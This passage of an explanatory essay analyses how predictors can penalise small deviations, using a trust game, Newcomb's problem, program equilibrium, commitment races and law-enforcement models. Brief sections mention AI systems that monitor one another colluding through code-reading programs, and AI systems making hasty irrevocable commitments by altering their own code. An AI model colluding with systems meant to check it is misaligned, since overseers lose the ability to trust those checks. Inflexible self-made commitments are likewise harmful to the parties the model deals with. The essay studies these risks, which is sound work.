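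Penalties also differ in who bears the cost. If Alice trusts a 5% robot only 83.3% of the time, she and Bob lose the profit from the deals she turns down, so she expects 11.7 and he expects 20. If she could trust it every time and collect a fine of 0.8 for each percentage point of deviation, Bob would still expect 20, but she would expect 18. The fine gives Alice money that would be lost if she turned down deals, but she needs a way to make Bob pay it.

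The level of the payments also affects who takes part. If Alice only withholds trust, Bob can't end up with less than 0, so he has no reason to stay away. A fine can leave him with less than that. At 5 for each percentage point, an agent who couldn't get below 5% would make 24 from the deal but pay 25 in fines, so it would do better by not taking part. Alice would then lose a customer worth 14 to her even without the fine. If Alice instead pays a bonus to anyone who presents a reliable robot, some people will build one just to collect the money, including people with no worthwhile investment to offer.

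The two descriptions are no longer equivalent if the agent can influence the baseline. Suppose Alice rewards improvement, paying 1 for each percentage point by which Bob's new robot is more reliable than his last. Bob can first show her one that defects half the time, then replace it with a fully reliable one and collect 50. If he had sent the reliable robot at the start, he would have received nothing extra. If Alice instead fines only robots that are worse than their predecessors, Bob still has a reason to begin with a bad one. She can remove this incentive by fixing the baseline before she meets him, or by basing it on the behaviour of many other agents.

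### Agents that choose one act at a time

All these rules work by giving the agent a reason to choose a low deviation probability. They therefore work only if the agent chooses its probabilities before the predictor responds and takes that response into account. Bob does both when he builds the robot. He doesn't need unusual views about decision theory to do so, because his choice of robot causes Alice to trust it or walk out. But if the robot decides for itself after Alice has trusted it, and considers only the payoffs still available, it will defect whatever response rule Alice might have announced.

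The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the agent decides in front of the boxes and takes the prediction as fixed. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more however likely the million is to be there, so the response rule that set that likelihood doesn't affect the choice. A harsher rule leaves this agent poorer without making it more reliable. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which counts only an act's effects, reasons this way. Neal reports that under Aaronson's proportional rule, causal decision theory recommends never taking just one box. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by the payoff the agent should expect given that it takes that act, recommends always taking just one.

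Some learning algorithms end up in the same position without relying on any theory. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that learn by trial and error. The programs keep a running estimate of the reward from each action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the second box holds 10 or nothing, and taking both boxes adds 5. The predictor follows the proportional rule.

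A program that takes both boxes with probability ε earns 10 − 5ε on average, so its best policy is always to take one. But when it takes both boxes 10% of the time, the second box is full in 90% of rounds, regardless of what the program does in that round. It therefore observes an average of 9 from taking one box and 14 from taking both, so it shifts towards taking both, and the predictor fills the box less often. By the time the program takes both boxes 90% of the time, the averages have fallen to 1 and 6, and taking both still looks better by 5. If the program settles on always taking both, it earns 5 a round instead of 10.

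Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They consider programs that more and more reliably choose the action they estimate to be best, and whose estimates become accurate if their policy settles down. Such a program can settle only on a policy in which every action it takes is the best available, given that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

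A steeper response rule wouldn't help the program, because the second box is always equally likely to be full whichever action it takes, and the two rewards always differ by 5. A strict rule, which fills the box only when the deviation probability is exactly zero, would make things worse. A program that keeps experimenting always has some probability of deviating, so it would never find money in the second box.

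The result depends on the program continuing to try both actions. If it stops taking both boxes too early, it can settle on taking one, because it never learns that taking both would earn more. The predictor must also respond to the program's probabilities of taking each action. If it could foresee the action itself, the program would find the box full when it took one box and empty when it took both, and ordinary learning would lead it to take one. Bell and colleagues chose a predictor that knows only the probabilities because they thought it more realistic for AI systems, which can at least act pseudo-randomly, while their source code may reveal the odds.

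An algorithm can avoid the trap by evaluating whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that considers several probabilities of taking one box, calculates the expected reward from each, including the effect of the predictor's response, and picks the best. The first box holds $1 and the second holds either $10 or nothing. If the agent takes both boxes with probability ε, a predictor of accuracy α fills the second with probability α − (2α − 1)ε. Going from always taking one box to always taking both therefore lowers the expected contents of the second box by $10(2α − 1) and gains the agent $1, so taking one box has the higher expected reward if α is above 55%. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, the agent switched between taking both boxes and taking one at that accuracy.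 It was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the simulations confirm that an agent that evaluates policies will respond to the predictor's rule once it knows the rule, but they don't test the harder task of learning the rule from experience.

An agent that chooses one act at a time may still respond if it is unsure whether it is the real chooser or a simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from the idea that Omega might predict the agent by simulating it, which would leave the agent unsure which it is. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes Omega to put in the million. If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. An agent that thinks the two equally likely expects to be $499,500 better off by taking one box, even if it counts only what its act brings about. Any chance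 above 1 in 1,001 of being the simulation would be enough to make taking one box the better choice.

Cooper and colleagues extend this idea to other response rules. A single simulation produces the proportional rule. For any rule that changes continuously with the agent's probabilities, they show that a series of simulation models can approximate it as closely as desired. They also show that the policy the agent would have chosen in advance is then close to one that a causal agent could accept. A causal agent might accept other policies too, so this doesn't guarantee that it will choose the best one.

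The argument fails for some rules that jump, where no reasonable belief about being a simulation will always let a causal agent accept the best policy. The positive results don't cover the strict rule because it jumps at zero, where the smallest deviation reduces the reward from everything to nothing. Omega can approximate a strict rule more closely by running more simulations, but no finite number makes the match exact. Even if Omega ran a thousand simulations and required the agent to take one box in all of them, an agent who took both boxes once in a million games would pass 99.9% of the time.

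## Whether the predictor will carry out the penalty

A strict or graded rule works only if Bob believes that Alice will follow it. If he sends a 99% robot anyway, following either rule costs her money and can't change the robot he has already built. So Alice needs a commitment too, and Bob has as much reason to doubt it as she has to doubt his.

### What refusing costs

Against a robot that is 99% reliable, a strict rule costs Alice $18,800, while the graded rule costs about $720 on average. The table shows how these costs, in thousands of dollars, change with the robot's reliability.

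| Deviation probability | Cost of the strict rule | Average cost of the graded rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.88 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 18.80 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 14.00 | 2.33 |
| 7.3% | 11.24 | 2.54 |
| 10% | 8.00 | 2.29 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

A strict rule is hardest to enforce against the smallest deviations, because the robots that deviate least are most worth trusting. The cost of the graded rule is very small for these deviations, and its average cost never rises much above 2.5.

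However, Alice can still be strongly tempted to skip a penalty whose average loss is small. Suppose she plans to draw a number from 1 to 100 and walk out if it is above 96, and she draws 98. The robot is still worth 18.8, so she faces the same loss as under a strict rule and may want to draw again. She can avoid this by lending about $96,000 instead of $100,000, because she then gives up roughly 0.72 every time and never faces the larger loss.

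Alice could also leave a deposit with someone who can check both the robot and the loan, and who keeps the money if she lends more than her rule allows. A strict rule would require a $20,000 deposit, because trusting an almost perfect robot is worth nearly that much. For the graded rule with smaller loans, $2,600 would be enough.

Without such a device, neither rule is credible. When examining the robot costs nothing, it is an equilibrium for Alice to be strict and Bob to send a fully reliable robot, because Bob would lose by sending anything else and Alice gains nothing by changing a rule she never has to apply. But a subgame-perfect equilibrium also requires each party's plan to be a best response in situations that never arise. Neither refusing a 99% robot nor lending it $96,000 is Alice's best response, so neither rule meets this requirement.

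### A safer way to trust

A smaller loan that reduces Alice's profit and possible loss in the same proportion is never her best response, because if lending $100,000 is worthwhile, so is lending each of those dollars. She needs an option with less risk relative to its profit. Kovařík and colleagues add such an option, called partial trust, to the trust game. If Alice chooses it, she and Bob make 10 each when the robot cooperates, and the robot takes 25 from her when it defects. Her profit is half what it would be under full trust, but her possible loss is only a quarter as large. She might, for example, secretly register her business in a place with higher taxes and more secure banks. She has to do this secretly because a robot that knew how far she trusted it could adjust its behaviour, and trust would collapse as it does in the original game.

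If the robot defects with probability ε, Alice's expected payoff is 20 − 120ε from full trust and 10 − 35ε from partial trust. These are equal when ε is 10/85, so she prefers partial trust once the robot cooperates less than 75/85 of the time, or about 88.2% (Kovařík and colleagues print 88.3%). Bob makes 29.4 if his robot cooperates exactly that often. If it cooperates any less, his payoff drops to about 11.8, so he stops there. Alice then makes 5.9 before any fee, compared with nothing in the original game. Bob has no reason to doubt that Alice will impose this penalty, because she benefits from doing so.

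If examining the robot costs Alice 2, Bob can't send the same robot every time, because she would then have no reason to examine it. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues describe, he usually sends the 88.2% robot but occasionally sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes examines the robot and then either trusts it fully or walks out. Otherwise, she trusts it partially without examining it.

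In equilibrium, Bob sends the defecting robot 8% of the time. This makes Alice indifferent about examining the robot, because skipping the examination saves her 2 but gives her an 8% chance of losing 25, an expected loss of 2. Alice examines the robot 31% of the time, which makes Bob's two robots equally profitable. On average, she makes 3.4 and he makes 17.2, compared with 0 each in the equilibrium without prediction.

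Kovařík and colleagues prove that a low enough fee allows such an equilibrium in a class of games. In these games, Bob chooses between cooperating and defecting, and Alice chooses among several degrees of trust. More trust brings both of them more if Bob cooperates, but exposes Alice to a larger loss if he defects. At least one form of partial trust must offer Alice a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust does. In the example, the ratios are 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. Bob must also value full trust highly enough compared with the other outcomes.

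This last condition rules out some options that look ideal. Suppose Alice can buy cheap insurance that lowers both parties' profits from $20,000 to $19,240 and limits what the robot can steal to $25,000. She would switch to it as soon as the deviation probability passed 1%, and once insured, she would accept any robot up to 43.5%. Bob makes $20,800 on average if he sends a 1% robot and $21,700 if he sends a 43.5% robot, so he sends the latter and Alice makes nothing on average. If the insurance also cut Bob's share of the profit to $10,000, the 43.5% robot would earn him only $16,500 on average, and he would send the 1% robot. So the alternative has to be nearly as good as full trust for Alice and much worse for Bob.

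### A reputation for refusing

Alice has another reason to refuse a 99% robot if people she deals with later will hear about it. Suppose they believe in her strict rule until she breaks it, and then send robots that defect one time in six, from which she earns nothing. Trusting a 99% robot earns her 18.8 now and 0 from then on, while refusing it earns her nothing now but 20 from each later deal. Refusing is better if the chance of another deal after each one is above about 48%. Under the graded rule with smaller loans, she never gains more than about 2.5 by breaking the rule, so a 12% chance of another deal is enough to make keeping it better.

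If she draws random numbers instead, other people will find it hard to tell whether she is following the rule, because they can see whether she trusted a robot but not the probability with which she did so. If Alice followed the graded rule, she would trust 50 robots of 99% reliability in a row about 14% of the time, and 100 in a row about 2% of the time. So she could ignore the rule, trust every one of them, and attribute it to chance for quite a while. She could prevent this suspicion by using a public lottery number for the draw, which anyone could check.

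In *Reputation for Playing Mixed Actions*, Pei (2021) studies when a player can gain such a reputation without a public draw. A patient player meets an endless series of opponents, each of whom plays once and can see all past actions but not the probabilities behind them. The opponents think the patient player might be a committed type who always plays the same mixed strategy. If their best reply to that strategy doesn't depend on anything hidden from them, earlier results by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine show that a sufficiently patient player can secure at least roughly the payoff of a real commitment by playing the strategy in every round. Once the player's actions have matched the strategy's frequencies for long enough, opponents expect the same frequencies to continue.

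The guarantee is weaker if the patient player knows something that affects the opponents' best reply. In Pei's example, consumers want a firm's best product in only one of three possible states, and only the firm knows the true state. If the committed type always makes a high effort, a patient firm in the good state gets at least 1 per round in every equilibrium. If the committed type occasionally makes an intermediate effort, there is an equilibrium in which the firm gets only 1/2, however patient it is. In that equilibrium, consumers take high effort in the first round as a sign of one bad state and intermediate effort as a sign of the other, so they stop wanting the best product in both cases.

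Pei finds that a reputation for a mixed strategy is safe only if the bad states are together unlikely enough. Each bad state has a limit on how probable it can be, relative to the committed type, before opponents change their reply. If two bad states each reach 60% of their limits, the total is 120% and the guarantee can fail, even where a reputation for a single fixed action would survive.

The trust game is one of the easier cases, because Bob's payoffs depend only on whether Alice trusts the robot and what the robot does. The game would be harder if, for example, Alice knew whether the money could be traced after a theft and Bob didn't. He might then take her trust or refusal as a hint about whether the money is traceable. A smaller loan of a fixed size removes the randomness, but Bob could still take it as a hint.

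Pei's players move at the same time and reveal an action in every round, while Alice's rule is about how she would respond to something that may never happen. If everyone believes she will follow the rule, nobody sends a 99% robot, so nobody sees her refuse one. Her reputation would have to come from early refusals, or from refusing the occasional agent who deviates anyway.

### A predictor with a record to protect

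In Newcomb's problem, Omega has no money at stake, but later agents look at its record. A strict Omega leaves the box empty for agents who take one box 99% of the time, so its record will show that it was right about them only 1% of the time. Under the proportional rule, it is right 98% of the time. With the smallest sufficient cut, its accuracy is barely below the 99% it would get by always putting the million in.

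How much Omega hurts its record by punishing 99% one-boxers depends on how many of them it meets. If everyone else always takes one box, a strict Omega's accuracy stays above the 50.05% needed to make one-boxing attractive until just over half of all agents are 99% one-boxers. If the strict rule works, few agents will keep a 1% chance of taking both boxes. But if many can't get that chance below 1%, punishing them will ruin Omega's record.

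In *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, Weber (2016) models a predictor that cares about a different kind of accuracy. The predictor announces that it will put in the million only if the agent is certain to take one box. The agent then chooses a probability of taking both, believing there is some chance that the predictor will see this choice and be able to change the contents of the box. The predictor's payoff is 0 if the contents match its announced rule and −1 if they don't.

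For this predictor, leaving the box empty is the correct response to an agent with a 99% chance of taking one box, whichever choice the agent then makes. Carrying out the penalty is therefore its best response, so the strict rule is credible. Randomising gains the agent nothing, since any chance of taking both boxes forfeits the million whenever the predictor can react. A risk-neutral agent takes one box if it believes the predictor has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of reacting, the ratio of $1,000 to $1 million. Weber's predictor anticipates this and is always right.

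Weber finds an exception for agents who like risk. Such an agent may prefer to take one box if the box starts empty, hoping the predictor fills it, and to take both if the box starts full, hoping the predictor doesn't empty it. The predictor's initial choice is then wrong either way. For an agent who values $2 million four times as much as $1 million, this happens when the agent believes the chance of a reaction is between one in a million and about one in 500. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, the predictor threatens to leave the box empty whatever the agent does. This threat isn't credible, because the predictor would want to fill the box if the agent did take only one.

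Weber makes the strict rule credible by giving the predictor a preference for keeping its word. The same preference would make a tolerant rule credible if the predictor had announced one instead. In Newcomb's problem, a very slight preference is enough because the predictor loses nothing by leaving the box empty, but Alice would have to care about her rule more than about $18,800.

### Programs that read each other

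Alice can also avoid temptation by letting a program decide for her. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's source code before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player gains by switching to a different program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets −1.

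Tennenholtz's simplest example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they both get 2. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 0. Defection is the best reply to any move in a single prisoner's dilemma, so punishing doesn't lower the punisher's payoff. In the trust game it does, but a program with the strict rule written into it would refuse a 99% robot anyway, and Alice could not reconsider.

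One weakness of CliqueBot is that it defects even against a program that behaves identically but has an extra space in its code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2025) describes an alternative called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") is a version that limits the length of the proof. If the limit is high enough, two copies of DupocBot both find the proof and cooperate, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic.

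DupocBot in effect follows a strict rule. It would defect against a program with a 1% chance of defecting, because nobody can prove that such a program will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues themselves consider only programs that don't randomise.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) uses simulation instead of proof. If two programs each had to simulate the other before acting, they would never finish. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating without simulating anything with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulating how the other program plays against it and copying that move. Each layer of simulation then has a 1% chance of being the last, so the process ends, and two copies of the program always cooperate. Small differences in code don't matter, because the program responds only to behaviour.

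Copying a simulated action comes close to the proportional rule. If the other program defects 1% of the time, Oesterheld's program defects against it about 0.99% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 when the other player defects, so a 1% deviation loses about 0.02 on average, which is enough to deter it. In the trust game, copying one simulated run would amount to a single test, which is too weak.

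None of these programs determines which rule Alice should adopt. Lin and colleagues note that program games have a folk theorem, which means programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what they could secure alone. In the trust game, these payoffs include 20 each, but also 33.3 for Bob and nothing for Alice.

The penalty also has to depend on what the other program really does. Duclaux and colleagues study partial transparency, where a program receives only a probability distribution over the programs it might face. Their version of DupocBot for this setting cooperates if the programs it can prove cooperative make up at least a certain share of the distribution. Unlike the original DupocBot, this tolerant version can be exploited. They also prove a limit on partial transparency. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that takes any action they like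 and that the other player can't distinguish from their original program. Then the equilibria in which players don't randomise have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, which for the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

Duclaux and colleagues matched eight programs against each other. Under full transparency, they found equilibria with full, partial and no cooperation. They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common, and every population they tried ended up cooperating fully. DupocBot sometimes took over, but more often it shared the population with programs that cooperate more readily. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player used DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9, so only some of the programs had to be as strict as DupocBot.

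Two of the pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite answer, 95.9% of the populations still reached full cooperation. With partial transparency, cooperation mostly rose as programs learned more about each other, except in some narrow ranges where they knew very little. The researchers don't consider this cooperation always desirable, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another could use the same mechanism to collude.

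### Who commits first

Weber's predictor announces its rule before the agent chooses. If Bob can settle on his robot before Alice has fixed a rule, he can reverse their positions, so that she has to respond to his choice.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes the general danger. Agents who care only about consequences will give in to a commitment someone else has already made, because resisting it no longer achieves anything. Each of them therefore wants to commit first. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out the window. If both drivers do this at the same time, they crash.

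Suppose Bob irrevocably builds a robot that cooperates 85% of the time before Alice has fixed any rule. Trusting it is worth 2 to her, so if she plays a best response she trusts it, and Bob makes 32. If she had fixed a strict rule first and he had known about it, he would have sent a fully reliable robot and they would have made 20 each. The table shows the outcome of each combination, with Alice's payoff first. The graded row again uses the limit itself, so in practice both payoffs against the 85% robot would be slightly lower.

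| | Bob fixes 100% cooperation | Bob fixes 85% cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts any robot worth trusting | 20, 20 | 2, 32 |
| Alice follows the graded rule | 20, 20 | 1.25, 20 |
| Alice follows a strict rule | 20, 20 | 0, 0 |

Alice gains 18 if she goes first, and Bob gains 12 if he does. If she fixes a strict rule and he fixes 85% cooperation, each without knowing the other's choice, they both get nothing. The graded rule makes this conflict much less harmful. Alice gives up only 0.75 compared with trusting the robot every time, and Bob ends up no better off than if he had been fully reliable.

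Kokotajlo is particularly worried about commitments that agents make before they have thought them through. He imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but have slightly different ideas of what counts as a fair demand. When they meet, neither can back down. He expects AI systems to find such commitments easier to make than people do, because they could alter their own code. He isn't certain that these commitments will be a big problem.

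The "first" party here is the one whose commitment the other takes as given, even if that commitment is made later. Alice might fix her rule a week after Bob builds the robot and still be first, if he predicted the rule and built the robot accordingly. This requires Bob to be a predictor as well.

### Refusing an agent that can no longer change

Once Bob's 85% robot exists, refusing it can't make it more reliable. But a commenter under the LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), whose title refers to artificial superintelligence, argues that refusal targets an earlier choice. The post compares an agent that has made itself immovable to a rock with an ultimatum attached. The commenter argues that refusing the rock's offer punishes the decision to become a rock, whether or not the rock can still respond.

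The trust game supports this argument as long as Bob can predict Alice. He makes 32 if she trusts his 85% robot, 0 if she refuses it, and 20 if he sends a fully reliable one instead. Locking in 85% is worthwhile only if he expects her to trust it more than 62.5% of the time. The graded rule sets the same limit for a 15% deviation. Bob can't change the robot later, but this doesn't affect the calculation because he makes his decision before the robot is locked in.

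The argument fails if Bob would have built the same robot whatever he expected Alice to do. He might have acted without thinking about her, or been unable to work out her rule. Refusing him then costs her 2 and deters nobody. Alice may not know which kind of person built a particular robot, but she can still work out whether refusing is worthwhile overall. Suppose a share s of the people she meets respond to her rule, and the rest send 85% robots regardless. If she trusts every robot down to 85%, she makes 2 from each person. Under a strict rule she makes 20s on average, which is better if s is above 10%. Under the graded rule she makes

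20s + 1.25(1 − s),

which is better than 2 if s is above 4%. So she should keep penalising immovable robots even if the great majority of their makers never considered her response.

The post's author originally thought commitment races were easy to avoid, because agents could fix a reasonable demand before looking at anyone else's. The only real deadline would be the moment they looked, so Alice would need to settle on a rule before examining the robot. The author also proposed a penalty that grows with the overlap between two demands, so that two sides who each claim 51% of a pie would get 47% each instead of destroying it all.

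A few days later the author found a possible flaw. Alice could add an exception to her rule and give in to agents who became immovable before they realised she would make this exception. She would gain whenever she met such an agent, and it seems she wouldn't encourage more agents to become immovable, since the exception excludes anyone who was counting on it. But if Alice reasons this way, becoming immovable without thinking about her response is a winning strategy, and the race may start again.

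The exception is safe only if the agent's ignorance was genuine. If Bob avoids learning Alice's rule because he suspects that ignorance will benefit him, his decision not to look responds to her policy, and she can deter it by refusing him. The commenter adds that if most apparent rocks turn out to be the work of people who hid their reasons, others will become suspicious of all of them and start refusing. To use the exception, Alice would have to know how Bob made his decision as well as how reliable his robot is. If she can examine only the robot, she has to treat all 85% robots alike, and the graded rule is better once more than 4% of their potential makers respond to it.

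## What it takes to detect a small deviation

So far Alice has mostly been able to read a robot's deviation probability directly. Many predictors can only estimate this probability by watching what an agent does, which is hard when deviations are rare.

### How many observations a 1% chance needs

If a robot defects 1% of the time, the chance of n independent runs without a defection is 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5% when n reaches 299, so Alice needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one defection. When defection is rare, dividing 3 by its probability gives nearly the same number of runs.

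| Deviation probability | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a defection | Chance of seeing one in four runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 34% |
| 5% | 59 | 19% |
| 1% | 299 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.04% |

No number of clean runs can show that the probability of defection is zero. A robot that defects 0.1% of the time would complete 299 runs without defecting 74% of the time. So a predictor who relies on samples can't apply a strict rule as stated. If she requires 299 clean runs, she is really applying a very steep graded rule.

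A single defection proves that the probability of defection is above zero, but it gives little information about how far above. To distinguish a robot that defects 1% of the time from one that defects 2% of the time, with no more than a 5% chance of error either way, Alice would need more than 1,500 runs. A tolerant rule with a threshold around 1% or 2% is therefore also hard to apply.

Alice rarely needs this much evidence. Against Bob, who chooses his robot with her tests in mind, the four runs from earlier are enough. If the robots come from a production line and defect either never or 1% of the time, she would trust both kinds, so she has no reason to pay for even one run. But if she stood to lose $10 million instead of $100,000, her threshold would be 0.2%, and she would want to know which kind she had.

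### Checking some of the time

A single check that reveals what the robot will do this time is much more informative than a sample of its past behaviour. If each check costs Alice 2, she has to decide how often to check.

In equilibrium, Alice checks only some of the time, since she would stop checking if she were certain that Bob's robot cooperated. In their earlier paper on predicting actions, Kovařík and colleagues solve a trust game in which cooperation gives each side 25 and a check lowers the predictor's payoff by 7. The agent defects 7% of the time and the predictor checks five times in six. The same method can be used to solve Alice and Bob's game.

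Let ε be the probability that Bob's robot defects and q the probability that Alice checks it. If she trusts the robot without checking, she expects 20 − 120ε. If she checks, she trusts it only when it is going to cooperate, so she expects

20(1 − ε) − 2 = 18 − 20ε.

Alice will mix checking and not checking only if they are worth the same to her, which happens when 100ε = 2, or ε = 2%. Bob makes 20 by cooperating, whether or not she checks. If he defects, he makes 100 when she doesn't check and nothing when she does, an average of 100(1 − q). Cooperating and defecting earn him the same amount on average when q = 80%.

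So Bob defects 2% of the time and Alice checks 80% of the time. He makes 20 and she makes 20 − 120 × 0.02 = 17.6, which is 2.4 less than she would make under full cooperation. Of that 2.4, she spends 1.6 on checks, misses 0.4 in profit because 2% of the robots never share any, and loses 0.4 to defectors she didn't check.

Each party's rate depends on the other's payoffs. If a check reduced Alice's payoff by 1 instead of 2, Bob would defect 1% of the time, but Alice would still check 80% of the time, because that rate keeps Bob indifferent. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, between certain critical values of this reduction, the predictor's strategy stays the same while the agent's changes linearly. Making the reduction smaller within such a range therefore makes the agent more honest without making the predictor check more often.

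The equilibrium without trust also remains. If Bob defects at least 90% of the time, a check costs Alice at least as much as she can hope to gain from it, so she walks out without checking. If a check revealed only the robot's probabilities, Bob could lower the robot's reliability until checking was no longer worthwhile, as described earlier.

### Heavier fines and fewer checks

Now suppose that a court fines Bob an amount F whenever Alice catches his robot defecting, and that the court keeps the money. Defecting earns him 100(1 − q) − qF on average. This equals the 20 he gets from cooperating when

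q = 80 / (100 + F).

Without a fine, Alice has to check 80% of the time. A fine of 100 lowers this to 40% and a fine of 300 lowers it to 20%. In principle she could check almost nobody if the fine were large enough.

Gary Becker made this trade-off central to the economics of law enforcement. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain from it. Someone who gains Y from an offence, and pays f if convicted, which happens with probability p, has an expected utility of

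p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y).

For a risk-neutral offender, this simplifies to Y − pf, so only the product of p and f matters. Halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the number of offences unchanged but saves money on police and courts. Becker concludes that society's losses are smallest when p is close to zero and f is correspondingly high. The case is stronger if offenders dislike risk, because they find a small chance of a heavy punishment worse than a large chance of a light one.

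The conclusion reverses for offenders who like risk, because they respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Becker thinks actual offenders may like risk. He notes that experienced judges generally consider the certainty of punishment more important than its severity, and that studies of seven felonies across American states support this view.

In the trust game, though, the fine F has no effect on how often Bob defects. Alice still compares 20 − 120ε with 18 − 20ε, and F appears in neither, so ε stays at 2%. The fine doesn't make Alice better off either. With a fine of 300, she saves 1.2 on checks but loses an extra 1.2 to defections she didn't check.

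In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) derives the same result for a game between the police and drivers who may speed. Drivers want to speed only if the police aren't there, and the police want to be there only if drivers are speeding. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise. Raising the penalty for speeding or the reward for obeying the law doesn't change how often drivers speed, but it reduces how often the police enforce the law.

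According to Tsebelis, economists miss this because they treat the police like the weather, when in fact the police respond to how many people speed. He calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island.

A heavier penalty can still work for a while. If the court introduces a fine of 100 when Alice checks 80% of robots, a defector expects to lose 60, so Bob stops defecting. Alice then finds that her checks never catch anyone, so she checks fewer robots. Once she checks less than 40% of them, Bob can again profit from defecting.

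As evidence, Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. This supports his view only weakly, since researchers could easily miss a real effect. The studies Becker cites did find fewer offences where punishments were heavier.

Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, agree that enforcement should be analysed as a game, but argue that Tsebelis's result holds only for some ways of linking the players. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, replies with two further models, one in which neither side knows the other's payoffs and one in which both sides have more options. In each model, penalties again change police behaviour but not the amount of crime.

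The trust game shows how much can depend on the details. If Alice keeps the fine instead of the court, catching a defector is worth F to her, and she is indifferent about checking when

ε = 2 / (100 + F).

A fine of 100 then halves the defection rate to 1%. This fits Tsebelis's advice to reduce offending by changing the monitor's payoffs. Making checks cheaper works for the same reason.

### Committing to a checking rate

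Bob keeps defecting 2% of the time because Alice would stop checking if he always cooperated. If she can commit to checking slightly more than 80% of robots whatever happens, he makes less than 20 by defecting, so he always cooperates. Her checks cost 1.6 on average, which leaves her with about 18.4 instead of 17.6, and she doesn't need a fine.

This illustrates a general advantage of leading. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a player who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game where both players choose at once.

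Commitment also makes a fine useful again, because Alice can check less often without Bob taking advantage of it. The table shows her payoff in three cases. In the first two she can't commit, and the fine goes to the court in one and to her in the other. In the third she commits to checking very slightly more often than the rate shown.

| Fine | Checking rate | No commitment, court keeps the fine | No commitment, Alice keeps the fine | Alice commits |
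|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 17.6 | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| 100 | 40% | 17.6 | 18.8 | 19.2 |
| 300 | 20% | 17.6 | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| 700 | 10% | 17.6 | 19.7 | 19.8 |

Much of the disagreement between Becker and Tsebelis is about which column applies. Becker assumes that policymakers choose a probability of conviction and then maintain it, as Alice does in the last column. Tsebelis assumes that police adjust their enforcement to how much people break the law. He claims that his result also holds when one side moves first, because police who enforced the law more than necessary would soon want to cut back, but the result holds only if they remain free to do so.

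Alice will also be tempted to cut back on her checks. If her commitment works, they never find a defector, and she could save 2 by skipping the next one. This temptation is much weaker than the one she faces under a strict rule, where refusing a 99% robot means giving up 18.8. A deposit of slightly more than 2 would be enough to keep her checking, provided that someone can verify that she makes the required checks.

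### Commitments that others see imperfectly

Commitment has worked so far because the other party knows about it. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that the advantage of committing first disappears if the second mover's observation of the commitment is even slightly noisy.

Suppose Alice receives a free signal of whether Bob's robot will cooperate, and the signal is wrong 1% of the time. If she is certain that Bob always sends a cooperative robot, she will treat any signal of defection as an error and trust the robot anyway. Bob can then send one that defects. So Bob can't always send a cooperative robot in equilibrium, and if both sides choose pure strategies, the only equilibrium outcome is that Alice walks out.

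Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ruling out mixed strategies. They showed that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation, and they gave a theory of why players would select it.

The trust game has such an equilibrium too. Bob defects about one time in 500. At that rate, a bad signal means a one in six chance that the robot will defect, which makes Alice indifferent between trusting it and walking out. She always trusts the robot after a good signal, and 19% of the time after a bad one. Bob then makes 19.84 whether he cooperates or defects, and Alice makes 19.76. Even if the signal is wrong 10% of the time, Bob defects only 2.2% of the time, and he makes 18.2 and Alice 17.4.

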